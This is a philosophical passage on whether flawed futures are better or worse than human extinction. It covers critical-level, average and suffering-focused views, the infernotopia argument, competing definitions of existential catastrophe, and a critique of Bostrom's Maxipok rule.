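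Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, *c*, from each person's welfare before summing. Suppose *c* is 2, and the well-run half of a future contains a trillion people with a welfare of 6. Each contributes 4, for a total of 4 trillion. Each person in the other half has a welfare of 1 and so contributes −1. If that half contains more than 4 trillion people, the overall total is negative, and the future is worse than extinction on this view, even though every life in it is worth living.

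Technology could produce such a future. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined an economy run mainly by software copies of human minds, many of which exist for only a few minutes or hours to complete a single task. Mogensen points out that lives this short would probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. A critical-level theorist would regard this future as a catastrophe, even though a totalist might welcome it.

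A drawback of a critical level is that it can rank misery above modest happiness. With *c* at 2, adding one person with a welfare of −3 lowers the total by 5, while adding ten people with a welfare of 1 lowers it by 10. Creating the one miserable person would therefore be better than creating the ten whose lives are worth living.

Average views have the opposite tendency, because they compare new lives with those that exist anyway. Most creatures that have ever felt anything were wild animals, and their lives may have been bad on the whole. If their average welfare was −3, adding people with a welfare of −1 would raise the average, so survival could be better than extinction even if nobody's life was worth living. Parfit illustrated the problem by imagining a hell whose inhabitants, on average views, should have children because the children would suffer slightly less than they do. Most philosophers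 take this as a reason to reject average views. However, non-philosophers who were shown concrete examples of populations by Mogensen and his colleagues tended to say that adding unhappy people was good if it raised the average.

### Giving priority to suffering

People can give suffering extra weight instead of changing how they count happy lives. If a unit of misery counts twice as much as a unit of happiness, the future with 5 units of good in one half becomes worse than extinction once the other half contains more than 2.5 units of harm. Prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, has a similar but milder effect, making a life at −10 worse than a life at +10 is good.

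Negative utilitarianism, the most extreme of these views, holds that only suffering counts. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that its supporters should welcome a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly, since everyone would suffer at least a little if they lived. Few philosophers hold the view now, but Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that two much more ordinary judgments imply something close to it.

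The first judgment is that some number of lives spent in unrelieved agony would be worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The second is that enough of these mildly bad lives can outweigh any number of happy ones. Mogensen also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that adding the same people to two populations never changes their ranking.

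It follows that even one life of agony is worse than any number of mildly bad lives. If it were at least as good as *k* mildly bad lives, then *m* lives of agony would be at least as good as *m* × *k* mildly bad lives, which contradicts the first judgment. By the second judgment, adding any number of happy lives makes the world worse if enough mildly bad lives are added with them. Replacing those mildly bad lives with a single life of agony makes it worse still. So no amount of happiness, for any number of people, can compensate for one life of agony.

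Since a long future will almost certainly contain at least one such life, extinction appears to be better than nearly any future, including very good ones. Mogensen thinks this is the conclusion's greatest drawback, though he mentions two ways to soften it. One is to define agony as suffering so severe that it is doubtful whether anyone will ever live such a life. The other is to point out that a ranking of outcomes does not settle what people ought to do. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* adds that the priority of suffering may be only one of several principles about value, and others might count in favour of survival. It also questions whether extinction would be bad if it resulted from people choosing not to have children.

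Some readers may think they already accept the conclusion because of Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Some citizens learn of the child and leave. Mogensen doubts that sympathy with them shows that the child's suffering outweighs the city's joy. Leaving does nothing for the child, and makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery, but that rescuing her would destroy that happiness. In this case, he no longer feels that the happiness must be given up.

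One can resist the argument by rejecting the second judgment and holding that some lives are so good that no number of mildly bad lives can outweigh them. One way to do this is to record welfare as a pair of numbers, the first for higher goods such as understanding and creativity and the second for ordinary pleasures and pains. The second number matters only when two totals tie on the first. One life at (1, 0) and a billion at (0, −1) then add up to (1, −1,000,000,000), which is still better than no lives at all. The drawback is that no amount of mild misery can outweigh even a little of the higher good.

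Writers who think an empty world would be better usually reject using force to bring one about. Simon Knutsson defends the peaceful choice to stop having children and says that nobody should advocate or engage in violence. Sauchelli (2025), in *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, argues that if human existence is bad overall, people have a collective duty to stop procreating, as long as stopping doesn't create more of the evil that makes existence bad. Both positions lead to something like *Last Generation* and give no support to *Earth Destroyed*.

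### The infernotopia argument

Someone who weighs small amounts of happiness and suffering equally may still be pessimistic about survival if they weigh large amounts differently. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses this possibility to argue against views on which value has a low upper limit.

The argument starts with common-sense infernotopia, a future in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who suffer excruciating pain throughout very long lives. Suppose this future is coming, and a new technology would either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or make the infernotopia ten times larger. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, people should use the technology only if the chance of the larger infernotopia is below 10%. (The paper attaches this figure to the chance of the painless end, apparently by mistake.) However bad the first infernotopia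 is, a larger one that is twice as bad seems possible, so there is no limit to how bad a future can be.

Now suppose goodness does have a ceiling, and common-sense utopia is already close to it. Give the utopia a value of 1 and an infernotopia that uses up one solar system a value of −1. With about 10²² star systems within reach, the worst feasible future has a value of around −10²², while the best is still worth only about 1. If the worst future has probability *p* and survival otherwise leads to the best, the expected value of survival is

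(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 10²²,

which is negative once *p* is greater than about one in 10²². That is roughly the chance of tossing a fair coin 73 times and getting heads every time.

Assuming that the future could be much better than common-sense utopia helps the case for survival less than one might expect. If the best future were worth a million common-sense utopias, the critical probability would still be only one in 10¹⁶. To offset the worst futures, a defender of survival has to assume that the best futures could be nearly as good as the worst are bad, which means that common-sense utopia is not close to the best.

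A limit on how bad a future can be would make much more difference. If no future could be more than 99 times as bad as the best is good, survival would have a negative expected value only if the worst future had a probability above 1%. But such a limit implies that once enough beings are in torment, filling another galaxy with victims makes things hardly any worse, which few people can accept. It is easier to accept that another galaxy of happy people would add little, perhaps because the victims would have a complaint and people who never exist would not. This explanation relies on the asymmetry between happy and miserable lives, which has its own difficulties.

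The remaining premise is that the probability is above one in 10²². One reply is that people who can end their lives will do so when life becomes unbearable, so a future could hardly contain vast numbers of people in misery. The main exception would be someone who deliberately creates suffering to extort concessions from those who care about it. The reply has some force for free adults, though even they may endure bad lives out of fear or duty. It is much weaker for captives, young children and animals, or for digital minds whose owners control whether they can switch themselves off. A designer could also create minds that suffer and still want to go on living. For the reply to defeat the argument, the combined chance of these cases would have to be almost inconceivably small.

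A critic could refuse to let such tiny probabilities decide anything, but smaller hells also count. An infernotopia in one billionth of the reachable star systems would have a value of −10¹³, so a one-in-ten-trillion chance of it would cancel the value of utopia. *Beyond Existential Risk* presents this result as a problem for views that put a low ceiling on goodness, and does not recommend extinction. On a linear view, where goodness can grow as far as badness, the sign of survival's expected value depends on whether very good futures are more likely than very bad ones of similar size. Philosophy alone can't answer whether they are.

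### Animals

Animals, not only humans, could be miserable in a flawed future. US farms produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, and many people who have studied the conditions believe that the birds' lives are not worth living. The economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk disagree, arguing that the chickens have plenty of food and water and that only about 5% die before slaughter. If the birds' lives are not worth living and future people farm animals on a growing scale, even a totalist who expects humans to flourish could judge survival worse than extinction.

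The value of human survival also depends on how it affects wild animals. According to figures Mogensen cites, the number of land vertebrates has fallen by an average of 28% over about forty years, largely because of humans. If these animals had good lives, the loss counts against human survival. But many species produce huge numbers of offspring, almost all of which die young, and some researchers conclude that suffering predominates in nature. In that case, human expansion may have prevented more misery than it caused. On critical-level views, the loss of wild animals could be an improvement even if their lives are worth living, so long as those lives fall below the critical level, an implication Mogensen calls astonishing.

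The way humanity ends therefore matters. An engineered pandemic would stop factory farming but leave most wild animals alive, because pathogens rarely spread between distantly related species, while the *Earth Destroyed* scenario would kill them all. Someone who thinks factory farming is terrible and nature is good should regard these outcomes very differently. Over a billion years the comparison may change again, since the Sun will grow too bright for complex life and only a technological civilisation could protect what is left.

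### Reasons that do not rest on welfare

Some people want humanity to continue for reasons other than how much happiness the future will contain. Samuel Scheffler argues that many ordinary activities matter to us only because we expect others to go on valuing similar things after we die. Someone who learned that humanity would soon end might see little point in researching cancer or writing a novel. James Lenman compares dismay at humanity's end to that of people who planned to have children and discover that they can't. Handfield considers this the most powerful kind of reason to prolong the species.

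The last generation's disappointment is a reason to postpone extinction, but some generation will have to be the last. If extinction comes a thousand years later, another generation will be just as disappointed, so from an impartial standpoint the delay may achieve little. The reason also depends on what kind of future follows. A scientist may take comfort in *Half Wasted*, where the inhabitants of half the galaxies can continue her work, but she would find little comfort in an infernotopia whose inhabitants can think only of their pain.

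The wish to conserve humanity for its own sake is a different kind of reason. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts it with the aim of maximising the number of happy lives, and argues that trying to sustain humanity is the right response to its value. This would explain why people want humanity to last but feel no need to make the population as large as possible. It is less clear what has to survive. According to *‘Humanity’*, people use the word "humanity" as if it referred to a corporate entity, independent of the individuals who make it up.

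Mogensen doubts that this kind of value can make survival better than extinction if misery predominates in the future. The case for preserving something valuable, even when one could replace it with something better, applies only to things that are valuable on the whole. If humanity's future would contain so much suffering that a totalist would prefer extinction, that is strong evidence that humanity isn't valuable on the whole. Robert Nozick thought humanity had already lost its claim to survive, and wrote that after the Holocaust its end would no longer be a special tragedy.

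Mogensen suggests that achievement may be better measured by its average level than by its total. Francis Ford Coppola's career as a director, for example, would arguably have been greater if he had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. If later generations are comfortable but accomplish less than earlier ones, people who value great achievements, like the second of Parfit's two groups, could also prefer a shorter history, even though nobody in the longer one suffers. Parfit reached the opposite conclusion because he cared most about the greatest achievements, which a later period of mediocrity doesn't diminish.

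Handfield expects that impartial reasons for humanity to continue will eventually become reasons to stop, because the longer the species lasts, the more likely it is to face conditions in which new lives would be wretched. The people alive then would still have projects and attachments that gave them a strong reason to want successors. They might have to choose between giving up those projects and attachments and creating people whose lives would be better not lived.

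## Where a flawed future counts as an existential catastrophe

Anyone who thinks extinction would be a great loss can judge flawed futures by comparing them with it. Writers on existential risk do this when they call some futures existential catastrophes even though people survive in them. A permanent and brutal world dictatorship usually qualifies. *Half Wasted* and a world that stays mediocre forever are less clear cases, and the leading definitions classify them differently.

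### From lost potential to lost expected value

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe, which counts only extinction, would miss the damage a flawed future can do. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) illustrates this with a story. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, and its surveillance makes rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. Under the simplest definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though the regime had already done most of the damage when it took power.

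Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* avoids this result by including both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls the future of a technologically mature civilisation "dismally" flawed if it realises only a small part of the value it could have had. Such a future needn't be unpleasant. His examples include a rich civilisation of machines that feel nothing, and one that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient of the best futures.

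Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortens the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and describes losing that potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. In passages quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he leaves the threshold vague but says that an event counts only if very little of the potential remains. An event can count even if there is a remote chance of recovery. It can also count without looking like a disaster. If humanity could do far better than it does now, locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child suffers nothing at the time but may lose most of what life could have offered.

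Five years earlier, Cotton-Barratt and Ord had instead defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Their definition is based on what one should expect humanity to achieve rather than what it could achieve, and this makes a large difference to which flawed futures count.

### The size of the loss and what to compare it with

Greaves makes the definition by expected value precise. Let *E*(now) be the expected value of the world as things stand, *E*(*C*) its expected value if some event *C* happens, and *E*(*X*) its expected value if humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

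*E*(now) − *E*(*C*) > α × (*E*(now) − *E*(*X*)),

where α is a large fraction below 1. In words, the event must remove more than a fraction α of the expected value that painless extinction would remove. Greaves says that one might set α at 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose extinction has a value of 0, the best feasible future has a value of 100, and the expected value of the future is now 10. If people become locked into a future worth 4, they lose 60% of that expected value. The lock-in is an existential catastrophe if the threshold α is 50%, but not if it is 90%.

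Whether a lock-in at 9 counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the benchmark. It removes only 10% of expected value, so it doesn't count at either the 50% or the 90% threshold. But it also rules out every better future, including the best feasible one, which it falls 91% short of. If the thresholds are applied to the best feasible future instead, the lock-in counts at both.

| Value of the locked-in future | Change in expected value | Shortfall from the best feasible future |
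|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −95% | 99.5% |
| 4 | −60% | 96% |
| 9 | −10% | 91% |
| 20 | +100% | 80% |
| 50 | +400% | 50% |

The last row is *Half Wasted* on a linear view, assuming its well-run half is as good as possible. In a world with an expected value of 10, locking in *Half Wasted* would be an existential eucatastrophe, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's term for an event that greatly increases expected value. Even with better prospects beforehand, locking it in couldn't lose more than half of expected value, because the expected value would have to exceed 100, which is more than the best feasible future is worth. Half of the attainable value is also more than a "small part", so *Half Wasted* doesn't meet Bostrom's standard for a dismal future.

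When loss is measured against expected value, whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how good the prospects were before it. If the expected value were 60 instead of 10, a lock-in at 9 would remove 85% of it and would count at an α of 50%. The same future would be an existential catastrophe if prospects had been good, but a minor setback if they had been poor. This is reasonable if the aim is to decide which events to prevent, since the harm an event does is the difference it makes. It may be less satisfying to someone who wants to know how far the future falls short of what people could have achieved.

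The best feasible future is a more stable benchmark, but using it can lead to stranger conclusions. In the example, a lock-in at 20 would double expected value but make 80% of the best feasible value unattainable. With a threshold of 50%, this would count as an existential catastrophe, even though anyone who maximises expected value should welcome it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make a similar point about Bostrom's definition, under which a mere failure to achieve something wonderful is a catastrophe because the future is compared with the most optimistic potential. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, they find it more natural to call this a missed opportunity than a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

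Bostrom can accept such verdicts because he denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. One could even be beneficial, for instance by preventing a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened. So the fact that something is an existential catastrophe is no longer enough to establish whether people should try to avoid it.

Greaves's condition has its own weakness. Because it uses extinction as the yardstick, the events it picks out are sure to be very bad only if premature extinction would be very bad. Suppose someone expects future misery to cancel future happiness exactly, so that *E*(now) equals *E*(*X*). The right-hand side of the condition is then zero, and any loss, however small, is an existential catastrophe. Greaves says that people who don't regard extinction as bad need another yardstick, and that the choice of yardstick would depend on their reasons. If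 they are worried about what humans do to animals, for example, they might compare losses with the intrinsic value of future human lives alone.

### A dictatorship with a small chance of escape

In a case that Greaves calls *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, a totalitarian regime takes over the world. The regime's structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it.

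Cotton-Barratt and Ord had used a similar case against Bostrom's definition. If the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe and humanity then escapes, the destruction of its potential wasn't permanent. If the takeover doesn't count, the definition leaves out the sort of event that people who worry about existential risk want to prevent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that humanity's potential isn't all-or-nothing.

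Potential could instead mean the value of the best future that is still possible. The takeover would then leave humanity's potential at 100, because the regime might fall and a free humanity might achieve the best feasible future. Greaves adds that, strictly speaking, hardly anything ever becomes impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could restore humanity atom for atom. Dismissing that possibility as absurdly unlikely makes the argument about probabilities rather than about what is possible.

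Potential could also be defined as the expected value of the future, assuming humanity always takes the best available action. Greaves rejects this definition because people fear many scenarios precisely because humanity would act badly in them. A humanity that always chose wisely would be unlikely to end up under a permanent dictatorship, for example, so the definition leaves out that danger.

The reading she accepts is that humanity's potential is simply the expected value of its future. Suppose the future is worth nothing if the regime lasts, and returns to an expected value of 10 if the regime falls. After the takeover, expected value is

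0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

The takeover removes 99% of the original 10 units, so it is an existential catastrophe even if α is 90%. The small chance of escape makes the situation slightly better but doesn't change that. This is why Greaves thinks definitions in terms of potential, once spelled out properly, are equivalent to definitions in terms of expected value.

A society that cannot do well differs from one that could but doesn't, and a defender of potential might appeal to this difference. The wasteful rulers in *Half Wasted*, for example, could start using their galaxies properly at any time. Convergence Analysis also distinguishes existential catastrophes from scenarios in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. This distinction may matter for assigning blame, but it seems less important when comparing a flawed future with extinction, because an ability that nobody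 will ever use adds nothing to how well the future goes. The future's expected value already includes any chance that the rulers will change their minds.

If the dictatorship later closes the escape hatch, expected value falls from 0.1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count this as another existential catastrophe, since it destroys most of the remaining expected value. The loss is slightly larger than the takeover's as a fraction (100% against 99%), but 99 times smaller in absolute terms (0.1 units against 9.9). Two existential catastrophes can therefore differ enormously in how much they matter.

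If people escape instead, expected value rises from 0.1 to 10, and a eucatastrophe follows the catastrophe. Greaves likes this description because it explains how preventing the takeover could be worth almost any sacrifice, even though its effects turned out to be far less bad than anyone had reason to expect.

One could avoid probabilities by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value. Whether the takeover was one would then depend on whether the 1% chance came true, and nobody could be sure while the regime lasted. More ordinary events would qualify too. If you help a stranger across the road, delaying them a few seconds may change which people are born later, and one of those people may found a permanent dictatorship a century from now. Greaves finds it odd, though not absurd, to call helping the stranger an existential catastrophe.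 A definition in terms of expected value avoids this result, since nobody could have foreseen the connection.

### A lock-in that nobody knows about

Expected value depends on probabilities, and people who live through a catastrophe may not know it has happened. In Greaves's *Secret lock-in*, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and because only its inner circle knows this, everyone else may go on hoping for the rest of human history.

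It seems clear that the catastrophe happened when the regime took power. If people eventually found out the truth, they would be learning about that catastrophe, not suffering another one. But conditioning, the most familiar way of updating probabilities, gives a different answer. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that the regime is permanent. A permanent regime makes the future worthless, while a temporary one leaves it with a value of 10, so the future's expected value is 8. If people then discover proof that the regime is permanent, conditioning replaces their probabilities with the ones they should have given that proof. The expected value falls from 8 to 0, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

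Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which means working out what would happen if the discovery took place, while holding fixed everything that the discovery couldn't cause. Finding the evidence wouldn't make the regime any more permanent, so the probability of permanence stays at 20%, expected value stays at 8, and the discovery is not a catastrophe. (In most of the situations one has to imagine, the evidence is misleading, which is strange but doesn't invalidate the calculation.) Decision theorists draw the same distinction in discussing Newcomb's problem, in which an action can be good evidence that you are about to become rich without helping to make you rich.

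Whether the takeover itself counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how one describes it. Suppose the future had an expected value of 10 beforehand, and the available evidence would give any such regime a 20% chance of being permanent. The event "a dictatorship takes over" then lowers expected value to 8, a loss of 20%, and isn't an existential catastrophe. The event "a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow takes over" lowers it to 0 and is an existential catastrophe. Both descriptions are true, but the resistance would have reason to believe only the first.

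Using objective chances would avoid this difficulty. The chance of recovery drops when the regime takes power, whether or not anyone notices, and learning about the drop doesn't lower the chance further. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities of some kind in mind. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future always had a chance of 1, and no event could change expected value. So we need the chances that appear in less fundamental theories, such as theories of politics. John F. Kennedy presumably meant a chance of this sort when he put the probability of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

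Greaves sees no obvious way to decide which theory the chances should come from, since psychology and social science describe the world at different levels. She leans towards evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly the available evidence supports each outcome. These are awkward too, because if a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, the probabilities in 2023 already reflect it, so supposing that it happened doesn't change them. Greaves suggests asking instead whether the takeover was a catastrophe relative to the evidence people had before it happened.

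Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an immense number of people this century, more than could be expected to live after 2200, and has them tortured all their lives. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and history returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. Greaves accepts excluding this case because nobody seriously expects such a brief spike of suffering, and because a narrower definition keeps attention on losses that would last. The exclusion doesn't matter when judging which outcome is worse, since the sadist's victims count as much as anyone else.

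### Where to draw the line

With an expected value of 10 and an α of 50%, a lock-in is an existential catastrophe if it leaves a future worth less than 5. A future worth 4.9 therefore qualifies and one worth 5.1 does not, though they are nearly equal in value. A future worth 0.1 also qualifies, although it is much worse than the one worth 4.9.

Greaves replies that nobody should expect a sharp line. The value of α is vague or arbitrary, and she considers this desirable because the ordinary concept of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. Many useful terms are vague. A doctor may ask to see every patient with a fever without believing that 38.1 degrees is much worse than 37.9, or that everyone with a fever is equally ill. The doctor uses the term to decide whom to examine, then bases treatment on the examination. Similarly, people can use the term "existential catastrophe" to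 focus on the events most likely to ruin the future without ranking those events against one another.

The exact line matters even less if few likely futures are near it. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes a comment by Bostrom that the concept is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He considers it less useful if they are spread evenly between the extremes.

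Even with a vague definition, some losses are well below any plausible threshold for an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, the strong world government that stops the terrorists also makes civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. 5% isn't plausibly "a large fraction", yet the loss is as large as the expected loss from a 5% risk of immediate extinction. Convergence Analysis proposes a separate category for such cases, "non-existential trajectory changes", and adds that "non-existential" doesn't mean unimportant. It would also change Ord's definition to the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, because "destruction" alone might suggest that nothing remains.

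Losses can also build up gradually. Suppose three events each remove 40% of the remaining expected value, so that it falls from 10 to 6, then to 3.6, then to about 2.2. None of them is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, but together they remove 78% of the original value. One can treat the whole sequence as a single event, and Convergence Analysis argues that the term "existential catastrophe" should cover slow declines that nobody recognises at the time. In his discussion of climate change, Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the disaster itself comes much later.

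Given these cases, the comparison with "fever" supports using a vague label only to decide what to investigate. A government choosing between a small risk of extinction and a certain loss of 5% needs to know the value and probability of each outcome. A rule that considers only whether an outcome falls below the line would need a separate defence.

### Moral views inside the definition

Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the vagueness prevents replicable risk assessments. They say it leaves open how severe a loss must be, how likely it must be to last, and how probable a danger must be before it counts as an existential risk. Greaves's condition partly answers these questions. It measures severity by α, and it requires no separate test of how likely recovery is, because any chance of recovery already raises the expected value. But the condition deliberately leaves the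 value of α open, and people can still disagree about the probabilities.

Cremer and Kemp also object that the definitions contain moral views many people would reject. On Bostrom's account, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if a nuclear war kills everyone soon, and also if people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp think few people would consider these outcomes morally equivalent.

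Two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad, as the futures worth 4.9 and 0.1 show. But Bostrom invites the criticism by describing stagnation as comparable in seriousness to extinction. He also says that he defines extinction and stagnation in purely descriptive terms, and that only the categories for mature civilisations require value judgments. One can establish whether a society has stopped developing without deciding whether this is bad, but treating the stagnation as a catastrophe depends on a judgment about how much good the missing technology would have done.

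Ord's definition looks more neutral because it doesn't say what humanity's potential consists of. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's openness about his moral assumptions, which makes them easier for readers to reject. They point out that *The Precipice* treats an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe. They take this to mean a permanent return to life without agriculture, and doubt that people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality would have to find that abhorrent.

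Cremer and Kemp also see a problem in the order of Ord's plan, which is for humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what its potential is. People can't tell whether they have made their potential safe until they know what would count as losing it. Cremer and Kemp concede that this matters little for some dangers, since almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could remove many good options at once. The problem is more serious for flawed futures. Transhumanists, who hope that technology will free people from their biological limits, see slower technological progress as a danger, while others see it as a sensible precaution.

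Bostrom recognises that moral mistakes can be a source of existential risk. He imagines a completely reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that seemed best but was in fact dismally flawed. He concludes that people should keep their options open and improve their ability to recognise what is valuable. Cremer and Kemp reply to similar proposals that options are worth keeping only if they are morally valuable, so deciding which ones to keep raises the same disagreement about values.

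Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject. Scientists would study what could cause global catastrophes and what could cause extinction. Philosophers would separately study how bad extinction would be and which forms of society are better or worse, a field they call existential ethics. Estimates of the chance of extinction would then not depend on anyone's opinion of stagnation. The division would also prevent a common confusion. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six, and the media have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already recommended the plainer term "extinction risk" when people mean only extinction.

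The division works well for *Earth Destroyed*, which anyone can identify without a theory of value. Flawed futures would all belong to existential ethics, where people would still have to argue about them. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most moral theories condemn, and a future of permanent torment would easily qualify. Common-sense utopia is a much harder case. Suppose its inhabitants could never expand beyond one solar system. Someone who values it at 0.8 would still say that humanity had succeeded, but on a linear view this lock-in would lose almost all possible value.

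## Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom's Maxipok is the best-known rule based only on whether an outcome falls below the line. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The best feasible future is OK in this sense. *Half Wasted* probably is too, since it keeps half the attainable value. Someone who followed Maxipok strictly would want to avoid *Earth Destroyed* but wouldn't care which of the other two happened.

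### From astronomical waste to a rule of thumb

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) offered Maxipok as a corrective for people who want to do good but often choose projects that feel rewarding over those that would achieve the most. Work on existential risk feels less rewarding because no living creature is yet suffering from an existential disaster. He described Maxipok as at best "a rule of thumb, a prima facie suggestion", since morality has aims other than preventing terminal disaster.

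He gave the numerical argument a year later, in a paper on what he called astronomical waste. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans, he estimated, every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies would cost more than ten trillion potential lives. This looks like a reason to develop technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew a different conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could change the date of settlement by decades at most. Over a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes only 1% of what is available, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of that length to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. (People who care only about those who exist already, or will exist anyway, would have to weigh safety against the hope of living long enough to enjoy the new technology.)

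In his 2013 paper on existential risk prevention, Bostrom recommended Maxipok to anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, utilitarian or not, and repeated that it was at best a rule of thumb. His original reason for this caution was that people have other moral aims. That leaves open whether the rule is right for someone whose only aim is to make the long-term future as good as possible.

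Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, replied that Bostrom's reasoning doesn't establish even this. Bostrom compared existential catastrophe with delay, which does little harm because it ends. Some other changes might never end. If a set of institutions made every later century slightly worse, the loss would grow with the length of the future, as the loss from extinction does. Beckstead called such lasting changes trajectory changes and counted existential catastrophe as one kind among several. Bostrom's argument shows that trajectory changes matter enormously, but not that existential catastrophe is the kind that matters most.

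### Two ways to change expected value

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi develop this objection in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare any action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which people simply waste the time or money they could have spent on it. *P*ₓ is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens if people take the action, and *K*ₓ is the expected value of the future if they take it and no catastrophe happens. *P*_b and *K*_b are the same two quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe has a value of 0, the action changes expected value by

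*P*ₓ*K*ₓ − *P*_b*K*_b = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first term on the right is the action's existential impact, the part of its effect that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

MacAskill and Assadi's main example is the strong world government, which makes civilisation 5% less valuable but, by stopping the terrorists, reduces the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0. Let the future be worth 1 if humanity survives without the world government. Then *P*_b is 0.99, *K*_b is 1, *P*ₓ is 1 and *K*ₓ is 0.95, so the government changes expected value by

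(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Under maxipok, the government is the better choice, because it lowers existential risk and a 5% loss is not a catastrophe. But its harm to the future is five times as large as the benefit of the extra safety.

If the initial risk of extinction is *r*, the existential impact is *r* and the trajectory impact is still −0.05, so the two options tie when *r* is 5%. At an initial risk of 20%, the world government would be better by 0.15, and following Maxipok would be right. The tie doesn't depend on how good the future is likely to be, because if survival were worth only a tenth as much, both impacts would also be a tenth as large.

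Maxipok can lead to much worse choices than this. One of Greaves's suggested thresholds defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of more than half of expected value. Under that definition, someone who applied Maxipok literally would accept a world government that made the future 49% less valuable to remove a 1% risk of extinction.

The formula gives every catastrophe a value of 0, so it leaves out changes in how bad catastrophes are. Some futures that count as catastrophes are far worse than 0. A policy that halved the suffering in a permanent, cruel dictatorship might still leave it a catastrophe. The policy would then have neither existential nor trajectory impact, although it might do more good than anything else people could do. Including such policies requires a third term for these changes.

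### Dichotomy

Maxipok might still be a good guide if cases like the world government never arise. Bostrom suggested a reason to expect this in his 2013 reply to Beckstead, where he commented on futures that divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi turn this remark into a claim they call Dichotomy. According to Dichotomy, the difference Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be close to either zero or one very high value, and nothing people do can make anything in between likely.

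For example, suppose every future without a catastrophe has a value between 0.98 and 1. A world government could not then make the future 5% less valuable. Its authoritarian control would either lower the future's value by at most 2% or destroy nearly all of it, in which case it would be bad by Maxipok's standard too.

Dichotomy alone doesn't quite justify Maxipok. If nobody could reduce the probability of catastrophe by more than a tenth of a percentage point, raising the value of survival from 0.98 to 1 would do about twenty times as much good as the largest available reduction in risk. MacAskill and Assadi therefore also grant that people can appreciably change the probability of catastrophe, and that differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters.

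They also replace Bostrom's rule of thumb with a more exact claim: in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best on existential impact alone. For example, any action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. This claim can be tested in a way that a rule of thumb can't, but it is also much stronger than anything Bostrom said.

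Dichotomy looks doubtful at first sight, because an immortal dictator of the world might want to create the best possible society, the worst, or anything in between. Two of the arguments for it rest on claims about value already discussed. If value had a low ceiling, most flourishing futures would be close to it, though there could still be no limit to how bad a future could be. If the best uses of resources were vastly better than all others, any future that neglected them would be close to worthless, but MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether this is true. The remaining argument is about what people will do.

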